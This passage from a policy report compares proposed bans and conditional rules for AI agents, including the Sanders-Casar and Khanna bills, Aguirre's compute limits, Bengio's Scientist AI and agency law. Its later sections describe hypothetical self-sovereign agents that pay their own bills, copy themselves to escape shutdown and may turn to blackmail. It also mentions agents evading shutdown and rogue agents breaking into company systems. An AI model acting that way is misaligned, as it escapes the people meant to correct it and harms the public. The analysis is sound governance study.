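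The argument assumes that a trained system will plan to get as much reward as it can. Alex Turner disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that reward changes a system's habits during training and that the finished system need not care about reward. If he is right, many systems trained by reinforcement learning would behave differently from the agent in the table. Cohen and colleagues could reply that their definition covers systems that plan for any long-term goal, and that control over people is useful for most such goals. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the law depend on a system's goals, which inspectors may be unable to determine.

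It is also unclear how the proposal applies to today's language models. Developers first train them to predict human text, which the definition excludes, and then use reinforcement learning on tasks, such as repairing software, that usually end within hours or days. A regulator would have to decide how long a horizon counts as "long", and that decision could determine whether most coding agents are legal.

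### Forbidding a combination of abilities

In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who directs the Future of Life Institute, proposes drawing the line at systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, because he argues that the danger lies in that combination. He thinks people can control and benefit from more limited systems, such as a program that can predict the shapes of proteins better than any human expert but does nothing else, or a self-driving car, which acts by itself but only on roads. A system with all three properties could do most of what people do without needing their help, and he doubts that people could keep control of it if it was also faster and more capable than they are.

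Aguirre wants to keep developing what he calls tool AI, including powerful systems that lack one of the three properties, partly because he thinks most of what people want from AI, such as new medicines, does not require a system that can replace a person entirely.

The prohibition would limit computing power. No one could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, or run one at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The speed limit is roughly the peak speed of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a cluster running at exactly that limit would reach the training limit in about 116 days. Below these limits, systems would face stricter requirements if they were strong in more of the three properties. Developers of systems strong in all three would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if nobody proved negligence.

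The main problem is that some of the three properties are harder to add than others. Giving a narrow system general knowledge takes a lot of research and computing power, but making a general, intelligent model autonomous takes only scaffolding.

The computing limits partly answer this objection, because they apply whether or not anyone has made the model autonomous. But they give up the advantage of a narrow ban, since a model above the limit would be illegal even if it only answered questions. A dangerous agent below the limit could still be built and licensed, and governments would have to keep lowering the limit if developers learned to get the same capability from less computing power.

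### Replacing agents with a "Scientist AI"

Bengio has proposed a way to get many of AI's benefits without building agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions. The paper divides agency into intelligence, the means to act, and the pursuit of goals. A Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it would have as little means to act as possible and would pursue no goals in the world.

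The system would have two main parts. The first would propose theories that could explain the data and assign each one a probability. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a theory given the data is proportional to its initial probability multiplied by the probability of the data if the theory is true. The second part would answer questions by averaging over the theories, weighted by their probabilities. The designers also want the system to treat human writing as evidence that somebody wrote something, which may or may not be true. An ordinary language model first learns to continue such writing, and may learn to imitate people's goals and deceptions along with their knowledge.

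One use for a Scientist AI would be to check the actions of other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose that one theory has a probability of 98% and implies that an action has a 0.1% risk, while another has a probability of 2% and implies a 50% risk. A system that used only the most probable theory would estimate the risk at 0.1%, but the average weighted by probability is about 1.1%. An operator who blocks any action with a risk above 1% would therefore block this one only if the system averages the theories. The method works only if the system includes the second theory, and real situations have so many possible theories that any computer can only approximate the average.

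The 2025 paper is a research plan, and it leaves open how well such approximations would perform. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit with about $30 million from donors, to carry out the plan.

Even if the Scientist AI works, a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve some goal, carrying it out and reporting the result. A short program could automate this process, much as scaffolding does for a chatbot. The model and the program together would then have a goal, even though the Scientist AI itself would still have none.

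An operator could reduce this risk by using the same estimate of harm to screen the system's answers, so that it would not name an action likely to lead to a catastrophe. The screen protects against outside users as long as the operator keeps the model on its own servers, but not against the operator, or against a thief who copies the model and removes the screen. A Scientist AI is therefore a partial answer to Krueger. It weakens the claim that society must accept agents to get the benefits of advanced AI, but it still requires controls on who holds the model and what they connect it to.

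### The bills of September 2026

US legislators have proposed bans based mainly on what AI systems can do. Sanders and Casar's bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, reached the Senate on 23 September 2026 and the House the next day. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* lists the bill as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. It would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause other advanced AI, and forbid systems that might lead to superintelligence.

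Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they released on September 3, proposed to cover any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to the sponsors' later announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A system that only matches human performance would therefore no longer meet this part of the definition. A system would also count as superintelligence if it were capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

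The ban on systems that might lead to superintelligence is much broader. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six "precursor" characteristics and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of them. This would apply even to systems that a company uses only internally. The first characteristic is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*.

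The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law and a hundredth of Aguirre's limit. The Standard reports that companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. Regulation would then replace the pause for advanced AI that the bill does not ban, and developers would need the department's approval to deploy a model. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it.

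Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could individuals acting outside a company. Sanders and Casar compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees without decision-making power could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The government could also dissolve a company and seize its assets, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

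The sponsors justify the bill mainly by the danger of losing control of AI. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), cites recent cases in which companies' AI systems broke out of their restrictions. It also notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they would halt or delay development if their technology outgrew their safeguards. Some AI company employees endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

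Critics object to both the bill's breadth and its permanence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, and that it would cover current models as the sponsors themselves describe them. The sponsors may well want this. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, such as AI that develops new AI in place of humans. The objection is stronger against the bill's wording, because a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence might include almost any improvement in reasoning, although the list of six gives courts and companies something more definite to work with.

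Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised AI companies, opposes a permanent ban that only one country adopts. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), written when Sanders and Casar announced the bill, he supported a new agency and said a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years. The sponsors want international agreements and export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere, but their ban would bind American developers whether or not other countries agreed. Krueger's plan, by contrast, relies on the United States and China acting together.

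Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November, when Democrats won control of both chambers. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original House sponsor of the bill, called for a pause and a superintelligence ban on the first day of the new Congress. The current bills lapse when that Congress begins, but Sanders intends to revive the legislation in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. President Trump has resisted tighter oversight, and one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. He could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

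Casar suggested a narrower alternative in November, telling the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, might attract Republican votes. *Reason* notes that the existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

Representative Ro Khanna of California has planned a bill that also focuses on self-improvement. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity, according to Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*. By 29 September, Khanna had published only a summary and had not yet introduced the bill.

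The new agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models. Independent auditors would work inside each frontier developer and report to the agency. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Employees who disabled safeguards or off-switches would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. Khanna consulted nonprofits including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about uncontrollable AI.

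Khanna's approach partly answers Marcus's objection, since the agency could eventually approve self-improvement under set conditions. People who think no safeguards could make self-improving AI safe would see that possibility as a weakness. The agency would also need a way to tell when the safeguards were good enough, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that tests can show this for the most capable planners.

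Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported in September that bills in both the United Kingdom and the United States sought to ban superintelligent AI. A ban limited to superintelligence would not affect most current agents unless it also covered precursors, as the Sanders-Casar bill does.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a much milder American bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, addresses agents directly. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish guidelines for deploying them safely. Common Dreams reports that the guidelines would be voluntary, so the bill would not prohibit any agent.

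### Which of today's agents the bans would cover

The proposals differ considerably in how they would affect agents already in use. The table covers a shopping agent that runs unattended on a small model, a coding agent that writes and runs programs using a frontier model, and the research agents that AI companies use internally. The entries are interpretations because several proposals leave important terms undefined.

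| Proposal | Shopping agent on a small model | Coding agent on a frontier model | Research agents inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Allowed if it uses only the tools supplied | Forbidden if it can exceed its constraints | Forbidden if they can exceed their constraints |
| Adewumi and colleagues | Allowed | Allowed while people set its objectives | Allowed while people set their objectives |
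| Cohen and colleagues | Allowed | Probably allowed | Possibly forbidden, depending on how far ahead they plan |
| Aguirre | Allowed | Forbidden above the computing limits | Forbidden above the computing limits |
| Sanders and Casar | Allowed without a precursor characteristic | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| Khanna | Probably allowed | Probably allowed with a licence | Forbidden, until approved, if their work counts as self-improvement |

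The Sanders-Casar bill would probably have the widest immediate effect. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that, as of August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. These systems qualify if "automate" means performing a substantial part of the process, but not yet if it means performing all of it.

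The bill's other test, whether a system can "greatly accelerate" research, may be easier to meet. Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that the use of AI in research accounted for most of the acceleration. Doubling the rate of progress seems to be a great acceleration in the ordinary sense, though a court might disagree.

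The ban would affect far more than research laboratories because the bill bans systems based on what they can do. The same model can run research agents at an AI company and a coding agent for a customer. If the model has the forbidden capacity, the customer's agent could be illegal even if the customer uses it only to repair a website. The sponsors could avoid this by banning automated AI research itself, but then they would have to rely on the kind of restriction on use that Krueger expects people to evade.

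The pause alone would restrict the customer's agent less. A company that had already released a model could apparently keep offering it, but could not retrain or fine-tune it. It is less clear whether new scaffolding would count as modifying the system. If it did not, companies could keep making their existing models more autonomous during a pause meant to stop dangerous development.

Small models pose the opposite problem. A model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations would be exempt from the pause no matter how autonomously it ran, and would fall under the Sanders-Casar ban only if it displayed one of the listed characteristics. An unattended agent that wasted its owner's money or deleted files would usually remain legal under both American bills. This is reasonable because the sponsors are trying to prevent much larger harms, but neither bill would ban autonomous agents in general.

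A ban would be harder to enforce against agents that people build themselves from open-weight models. The Sanders-Casar bill forbids possession of a system with a precursor characteristic, so it could apply to someone who had downloaded a powerful model before the law passed. The government would still have to find the copy and show that the system had the characteristic. To imprison the owner, the government would also have to prove recklessness, which might be difficult if the model showed the dangerous ability only after someone else published better scaffolding for it.

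## The case for allowing agents under conditions

Many supporters of conditional regulation share the worries behind the proposed bans, but they object that a ban on all agents would also stop many uses that threaten nobody.

An agent that reorders groceries or files expense claims saves its user time, and its mistakes usually do little harm. Other agents may bring larger benefits. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of radiology. Software that classifies scans makes a radiologist slightly more efficient, while an agent that also compiled reports and asked patients basic follow-up questions could leave the radiologist time for many more patients.

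Usage data suggest that most agent actions are low-risk. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. The figure is at best a rough guide, because the company sells access to these agents and used its own model to classify the actions. Even at 0.8%, agents would take 8,000 irreversible actions in every million. But if the estimate is roughly right, a rule aimed at irreversible actions could leave almost all agent actions unrestricted.

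A regulator can also match the duty to the risk. Suppose an agent makes the wrong purchase with probability p, the mistake costs L, and checking the order takes time and attention that the user values at c. If the user catches every mistake, checking is worthwhile when p × L is greater than c. With a 2% error rate and a c of 50 cents, checking is worthwhile for any purchase above $25, assuming a mistake wastes the full price. The agent could buy milk without asking but would need confirmation for a flight, whereas a ban on unsupervised purchases would require confirmation for both.

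Permission gives operators a reason to stay visible. A company that runs an agent lawfully can lose its permission, and the authorities know where to find its records. If the agent were illegal, law-abiding operators would stop and the rest would have a reason to hide. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulators need to know who is using agents, and where, why and how, partly because some harms are slow and spread out. For instance, bias in a hiring agent might become apparent only when someone compares many companies. Krueger is one of the co-authors, so a person can support these measures and still want a ban on more powerful AI.

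Finally, governments can tighten the rules as evidence comes in. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that mainly required transparency from developers. In June 2026 he argued that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules modelled on aviation, with technical testing for frontier models. This approach works best when early failures are small enough to learn from, so the case for conditions is stronger for a shopping agent than for one that helps to build more powerful AI, where the first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

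### One purchase, from testing to compensation

Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan asking an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer, the company that deployed the agent, the user and the airline could each have prevented this. Regulators might impose conditions that apply at different points in the purchase.

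Before releasing the agent, its developer could test it on simulated shopping requests and count the mistakes. If it makes none in 300 independent trials, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. Even at such a rate, an agent that handles a million purchases a day could make thousands of mistakes daily. The result also applies only to the agent as it was during the test. Chan and colleagues point out that users and deployers may later fine-tune a model, connect it to new tools or structure their requests differently. Tests on grocery sites alone may not reveal the mistakes an agent would make when buying a flight.

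Limited permissions would have stopped the ticket at the payment stage. The user's bank could issue a card that works only in grocery shops, up to $60 a week. The model might still output an instruction to pay the airline, but the payment would fail, because ordinary software outside the model enforces the limit. The card also helps against prompt injection, in which someone hides text on a web page that the model treats as an instruction. But the restrictions make the agent less useful, and someone who wants help with travel has to give it a way to pay for flights.

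An approval requirement would make the agent stop before paying and show the user the item, price and seller. Most people would notice a plane ticket on a list of baking supplies, though they might miss the wrong brand of cream cheese. The airline could also refuse to complete the sale until a person consents.

The airline has to recognise agents to apply that check only to them. An agent identifier would show that software is making the purchase, and could be linked to a record of the person behind it and what that person has authorised. Chan and colleagues compare identifiers to watermarks, which mark text or images as AI-generated, except that identifiers would also cover an agent's actions. The policy analyst Dean Ball has proposed an identity scheme for agents, which the next section discusses.

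Logs record the original request, the pages the agent read, the tools it used and the payment. They could show whether the model misunderstood "Japanese cheesecake" or a travel site had planted an instruction, which might affect who pays. Real-time monitoring uses similar information while the agent is working, for example to freeze a $1,400 payment made during a grocery errand. The deployer is best placed to keep logs and monitor the agent, since the airline sees only its own part of the transaction. If people run agents without a deployer, the company that rents them computing power may be able to monitor large operations. Detailed logs also reveal a lot about a person's life, and Chan and colleagues warn that visibility measures can threaten privacy and concentrate power.

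The user also needs a way to shut the agent down. This may involve stopping other agents it has started, but Chan and colleagues say there is no established method for telling when an agent has created another. Cancelling the payment card is a useful backup because it works even if a copy of the agent keeps running. Neither step recovers money the agent has already spent. A sudden stop can also leave a task half finished, such as a paid booking with no passenger name, so developers have to plan how an interrupted task will end.

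The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would combine several of these conditions. The certifier would examine an agent's model, prompts, tools and intended environment before setting its maximum level. One way to set the level is to measure how much user help the agent needs to pass a test. Suppose an agent must get 98% of purchases right to pass, and it gets 99% right if a user approves each order but 94% if nobody does. It would receive a certificate for level 4, where the user is an approver, but not for level 5. If the company later connected the agent to a travel site, it would need a new certificate. That requirement would catch the kind of change that led to the plane ticket, but it could be a heavy burden for companies that often update their models and tools.

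Liability applies after the loss. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. Because several parties who could have prevented a harm may blame each other, they propose agreeing on baseline practices and identifying who departed from them. For example, if deployers were expected to ask for confirmation before large payments, a deployer whose agent bought an unwanted ticket without asking would have to pay for it. Liability covers mistakes that no regulator foresaw, but it gives little protection against operators nobody can identify or a disaster that costs more than the responsible company is worth.

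### What the law of agency adds

Lawyers have long dealt with people who act for others, and the legal scholar Noam Kolt applies that experience to software in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). Someone who hires a lawyer or an estate agent usually knows less than the agent, has to leave some decisions to the agent, and cannot be sure the agent is loyal. The common law therefore imposes duties of care and loyalty on agents. Economists recommend paying agents for good results, monitoring them and penalising those who break the rules.

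Kolt argues that AI agents create the same problems. A shopping agent might choose among hundreds of products using information its user never sees, and its developer might have set it up to favour sellers who pay commission. But the usual remedies may not work well. A bonus or the threat of a lawsuit does not influence software as it does a person, and AI agents may make decisions that nobody can interpret, and make too many of them too quickly for people to monitor. Kolt therefore wants new technical and legal infrastructure built around visibility, liability and what he calls inclusivity, which broadly means taking account of people other than the user.

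The law of agency also helps to decide whether the user has to honour a purchase. In the cheesecake case, the agent had no actual authority to buy a flight. Under the ordinary rules for human agents, the user might still be bound if the user's conduct had led the airline to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. If not, the airline could usually seek compensation from the agent for exceeding that authority. An AI agent is not a legal person and has no money, so the loss has to fall on the user, the airline or one of the companies behind the software. Agency law does not determine which company that should be.

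### Which rules are binding

Senator Warner's bill would turn several of these duties into law. He released a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. It was pending in the Senate Commerce Committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it later that month, and it lapses in January unless the current Congress passes it.

The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would require companies to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before their agents could use the interfaces that large platforms would have to provide. The FTC could let companies register by self-certifying, and it or an independent certification body would evaluate each registration within 180 days. People who run an agent only for themselves would also have to register, because they count as providers.

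An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, or use the user's data for advertising. It would have to keep real-time records and show them to the user on request. It could not hand its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. Users could not waive these duties, so companies could not remove them through terms of service. The FTC could deregister a provider for violations and would count each affected user separately when setting a fine.

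The draft bill might still give the cheesecake buyer little help. The ticket clearly went against the user's directions, but the draft makes providers responsible for having reasonable safeguards and for patterns of violations, and one bad purchase may not show that the safeguards were inadequate or that there was a pattern. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not say who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation, or when an agent can legally bind its user. The bill also does not address agents that operate the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Comet does. Warner has separately asked the Treasury how existing law divides liability for agents' mistakes and fraud, according to Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*.

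The European Union's AI Act is binding. Its disclosure duty would generally apply to a shopping agent, which would not normally count as high-risk. Amendments have postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the scope of this duty is unclear and depends heavily on one definition. LawAI suggests that this uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A binding duty can therefore produce less information than lawmakers intended.

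Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit what an agent can access, decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, and test and monitor the agent. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain responsible under ordinary law for what their agents do.

China has had binding rules on generative AI services offered to the public since August 2023. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A shopping agent that generates text for Chinese consumers would probably be covered, but an agent that a company builds and uses only internally would not. The rules mostly concern the content a system produces, and provide much less protection for someone whose agent buys the wrong thing.

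| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main effect on a shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Warner's AI AGENT Act | Bill, not binding | Registration, duties to the user, records and access to platforms |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Disclosure that the system is AI |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposal, not binding | The user chooses which contracts to confirm |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Voluntary guidance | Limits on access and points at which a person approves |
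| China's generative AI measures | Binding | Duties over generated content |

### Amodei's conditions for frontier developers

The same approach can apply before an agent exists. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies that develop the most advanced models. He called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He would instead let development continue under five conditions, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists:

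- Companies would assess the risks before training advanced models or using them internally.
- Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access similar to that of employees.
- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

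Amodei would also keep companies liable for failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with these rules, and would mostly let states adopt stricter ones.

The waiting period is meant to give people time to examine a model before it speeds up the next round of AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence. A 60-day wait delayed it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because companies could continue their research with the previous model, which was only slightly worse. Both delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce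 the risk. The estimate depends on the forecasting model and covers only one of his five conditions, but it suggests that most of the slowdown would have to come from the thresholds and the power to block models.

Casar replied that AI too powerful for people to control should be banned. Critics on the other side accuse Amodei of regulatory capture, shaping regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

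The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that the evaluators may not be independent. It reports that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR, and that the foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

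The objection about costs is a good reason to exempt small developers. California's law already does this by applying only above a computing threshold, and a federal law for frontier companies could do the same. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, which people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. An exemption that protects competition would leave out these models, which Krueger expects to make rules on use unworkable.

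The complaint about evaluators is harder to answer while developers choose and pay them. One solution is for the government to do the evaluations. In comments on a proposed framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster than a new private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

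Congress has not adopted any of Amodei's conditions. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, and VandeHei and Allen reported on 2 December that no new laws had followed. The Democrats' midterm victories have made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

### When people stop reading what they approve

The main objection to conditional regulation is that its conditions can become formalities. A user who approves fifty correct orders may approve the fifty-first without reading it. Anthropic's February study found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Once people rely on an agent, checking its work may also become harder. Chan and colleagues point out that users may lack the expertise to notice a malfunction,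 or be unable to stop an agent without falling behind their competitors.

Companies and regulators can both end up testing models without letting the results stop a release. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that a determined company would find hard to game. He also notes that the major laboratories already test their models before release, though a bad result does not necessarily stop them. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined requires a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator cannot block the model, and the developer can go ahead if the evaluation is not finished by a deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore do little more than delay the release.

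The best reply is to ask for approval less often. Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases a month, ten at $500 and ninety at $10, and gets 2% of each kind wrong. Without any checks, the expected loss is $118. If the user must approve all 100 and, paying little attention, catches only a fifth of the mistakes, the loss falls to about $94. If the user must approve only the ten expensive purchases and catches four-fifths of the mistakes among them, it falls to $38. These catch rates are assumptions, but asking about only the expensive purchases leads to a smaller loss than asking about all 100 as long as the user catches more than about 24% of the expensive mistakes.

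Some evidence suggests that people can supervise agents without approving every step. In the same Anthropic study, experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. The experienced users may have been replacing routine approval with closer attention to the agent's work. But users who interrupt more often do not necessarily catch the dangerous mistakes, and a programmer watching code appear is probably more attentive than someone whose agent is buying groceries in the background.

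Other conditions, such as a spending limit or a rule giving buyers a day to cancel an agent's purchases, work without the user's attention. For frontier models, the equivalent is to forbid release until the evaluator has finished. That makes the evaluation much harder to ignore, but a slow or underfunded agency could turn a system of permission into a ban.

Such limits are easiest to design when someone can state the possible harm in advance, as with money on a card. An equivalent limit is harder to define for an agent that helps write its successor's code. Evaluators would have to judge whether the agent's work was safe, and a later section examines evidence that the most capable models are becoming harder to monitor.

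## The view that inevitability is a reason not to ban

Most of the conditions discussed so far apply to a person or company, such as a developer who tests the agent, a company that keeps its logs or a user who is liable for its mistakes. Dean Ball expects agents that no person or company is responsible for. Mounk, in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, introduces Ball as a former White House adviser and the main staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan. In September 2026 Ball published the essay *On the Loose* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Like Krueger, he doubts that rules on use can keep AI under human control, but he concludes that a full ban on agents nobody is responsible for would probably make things worse.

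### Agents that pay their own bills

Ball calls these agents "self-sovereign", a term he takes from the computer scientist Dawn Song. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which Song co-wrote, defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can get the resources it needs to keep running without continuing human involvement. It would earn money, rent computing power, copy itself from one provider to another, and change its methods when they stopped working. One person could not easily switch it off, because there would be copies on other machines.

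Qu and colleagues describe four stages. An ordinary agent depends on a sponsor, who can end it by cancelling its accounts. An agent that covers its own costs no longer needs a sponsor, but its hosting company can still shut it down. Once the agent can rent new servers and start copies of itself, that company can no longer stop it. A fully self-sovereign agent also revises its own tools and strategies when a website blocks it or it loses a source of income.

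An agent can fund itself if its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs. The paper cites one model maker's figure of roughly a dollar an hour to run an agent, or $168 a week, and a report that a different agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts. Together, these figures would leave $32 for servers, tools and failed attempts, so breaking even looks possible, though one good week is weak evidence of a steady income. In March 2026 Qu and colleagues still saw several obstacles, including websites that ban automated accounts and attackers who could trick an agent into giving away its money. Agents have become much more capable since then.

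Ball distinguishes self-sovereign agents from rogue ones. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were rogue, because nobody had approved what they did. But they were not self-sovereign, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, where staff could have cut the power. A self-sovereign agent might do honest freelance work and pay its server bills.

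Krueger would probably count that freelancer as rogue too, since it is no longer under human control. Ball mostly reserves the word for agents that do harm or break the law. Much of the disagreement between them depends on whether an agent nobody controls can be acceptable if it behaves well.

### Why Ball thinks nobody can prevent them

Ball thinks today's best systems may already have the abilities an agent would need to support itself. Businesses want agents that can handle money, work for long periods and adapt, so developers will keep improving those abilities. An agent pursuing any long-term goal would have a reason to support itself, because losing its money or computing power would get in the way. This would be true even if it were not conscious and did not value its own survival.

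Better training might make one company's agents less likely to leave, but no one can impose it on every developer in the world. Ball also says he has met people, some of them well-resourced, who intend to release self-sovereign agents. He therefore thinks banning open-weight models would not solve the problem, and that people may even need more open-weight models for self-defence.

Qu and colleagues conclude more narrowly that central control affects how common these agents are but cannot prevent them entirely. Agents can spread across countries and hold cryptocurrency in wallets that no bank can close. Hu and Rong's *Sovereign Agents* (2026) similarly argues that running on decentralised infrastructure can make an agent impossible to override.

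How common self-sovereign agents are could matter a great deal, however. Qu and colleagues' condition for persistence is that copies appear faster than others can remove them. Suppose each copy starts another every ten days on average. If companies and governments remove 5% of copies a day, the population doubles in about two weeks. If they remove 12% a day, it halves in about five weeks. Even if someone released a new agent every day, the population would settle at around 50. Self-sovereign agents would still exist, as Ball predicts, but 50 of them would pose a very different problem from millions. Qu and colleagues reply that even rare systems can do disproportionate harm, as early malware did.

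Removal is also easier if agents need expensive hardware. Ball points out that running a large model takes a lot of computing power, and calls this the only natural limit on how far agents can copy themselves. Krueger wants governments to exploit this limit.

### How a ban could push agents into crime

Ball expects many self-sovereign agents to turn to crime. Competition between them could drive the price of online freelance work so low that it barely covers their costs, whereas theft and blackmail can pay well. An agent might, for instance, search leaked data for evidence of affairs and threaten to publish it. Qu and colleagues add that an agent set up for honest work could drift into crime if it adopts whatever methods earn the most.

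A ban on all self-sovereign agents would leave them no lawful way to operate. If the authorities try to shut down every such agent, an agent that steals faces no extra penalty. Ball compares such a ban to the war on drugs, in which he thinks a well-meant prohibition worsened the harms of the drug trade.

In a simple example of the incentive, an agent costs $24 a day to run and can earn $50 a day from crime. Each day the authorities shut down 5% of the agents they are pursuing, so those agents last 20 days on average. The table gives the expected profit over a year.

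| Policy | Lawful work paying $30 a day | Lawful work paying $25 a day | Crime paying $50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful agents may operate | $2,190 | $365 | $520 |
| All self-sovereign agents banned | $120 | $20 | $520 |

Crime is always more profitable under the ban, whereas without it lawful work is more profitable at $30 a day but not at $25. Ball's own prediction that pay will fall therefore weakens his argument, because being allowed to work gives an agent little reason to obey the law if the work pays almost nothing. An agent that mainly needs to keep operating for a long time might still choose the lower but safer income from lawful work.

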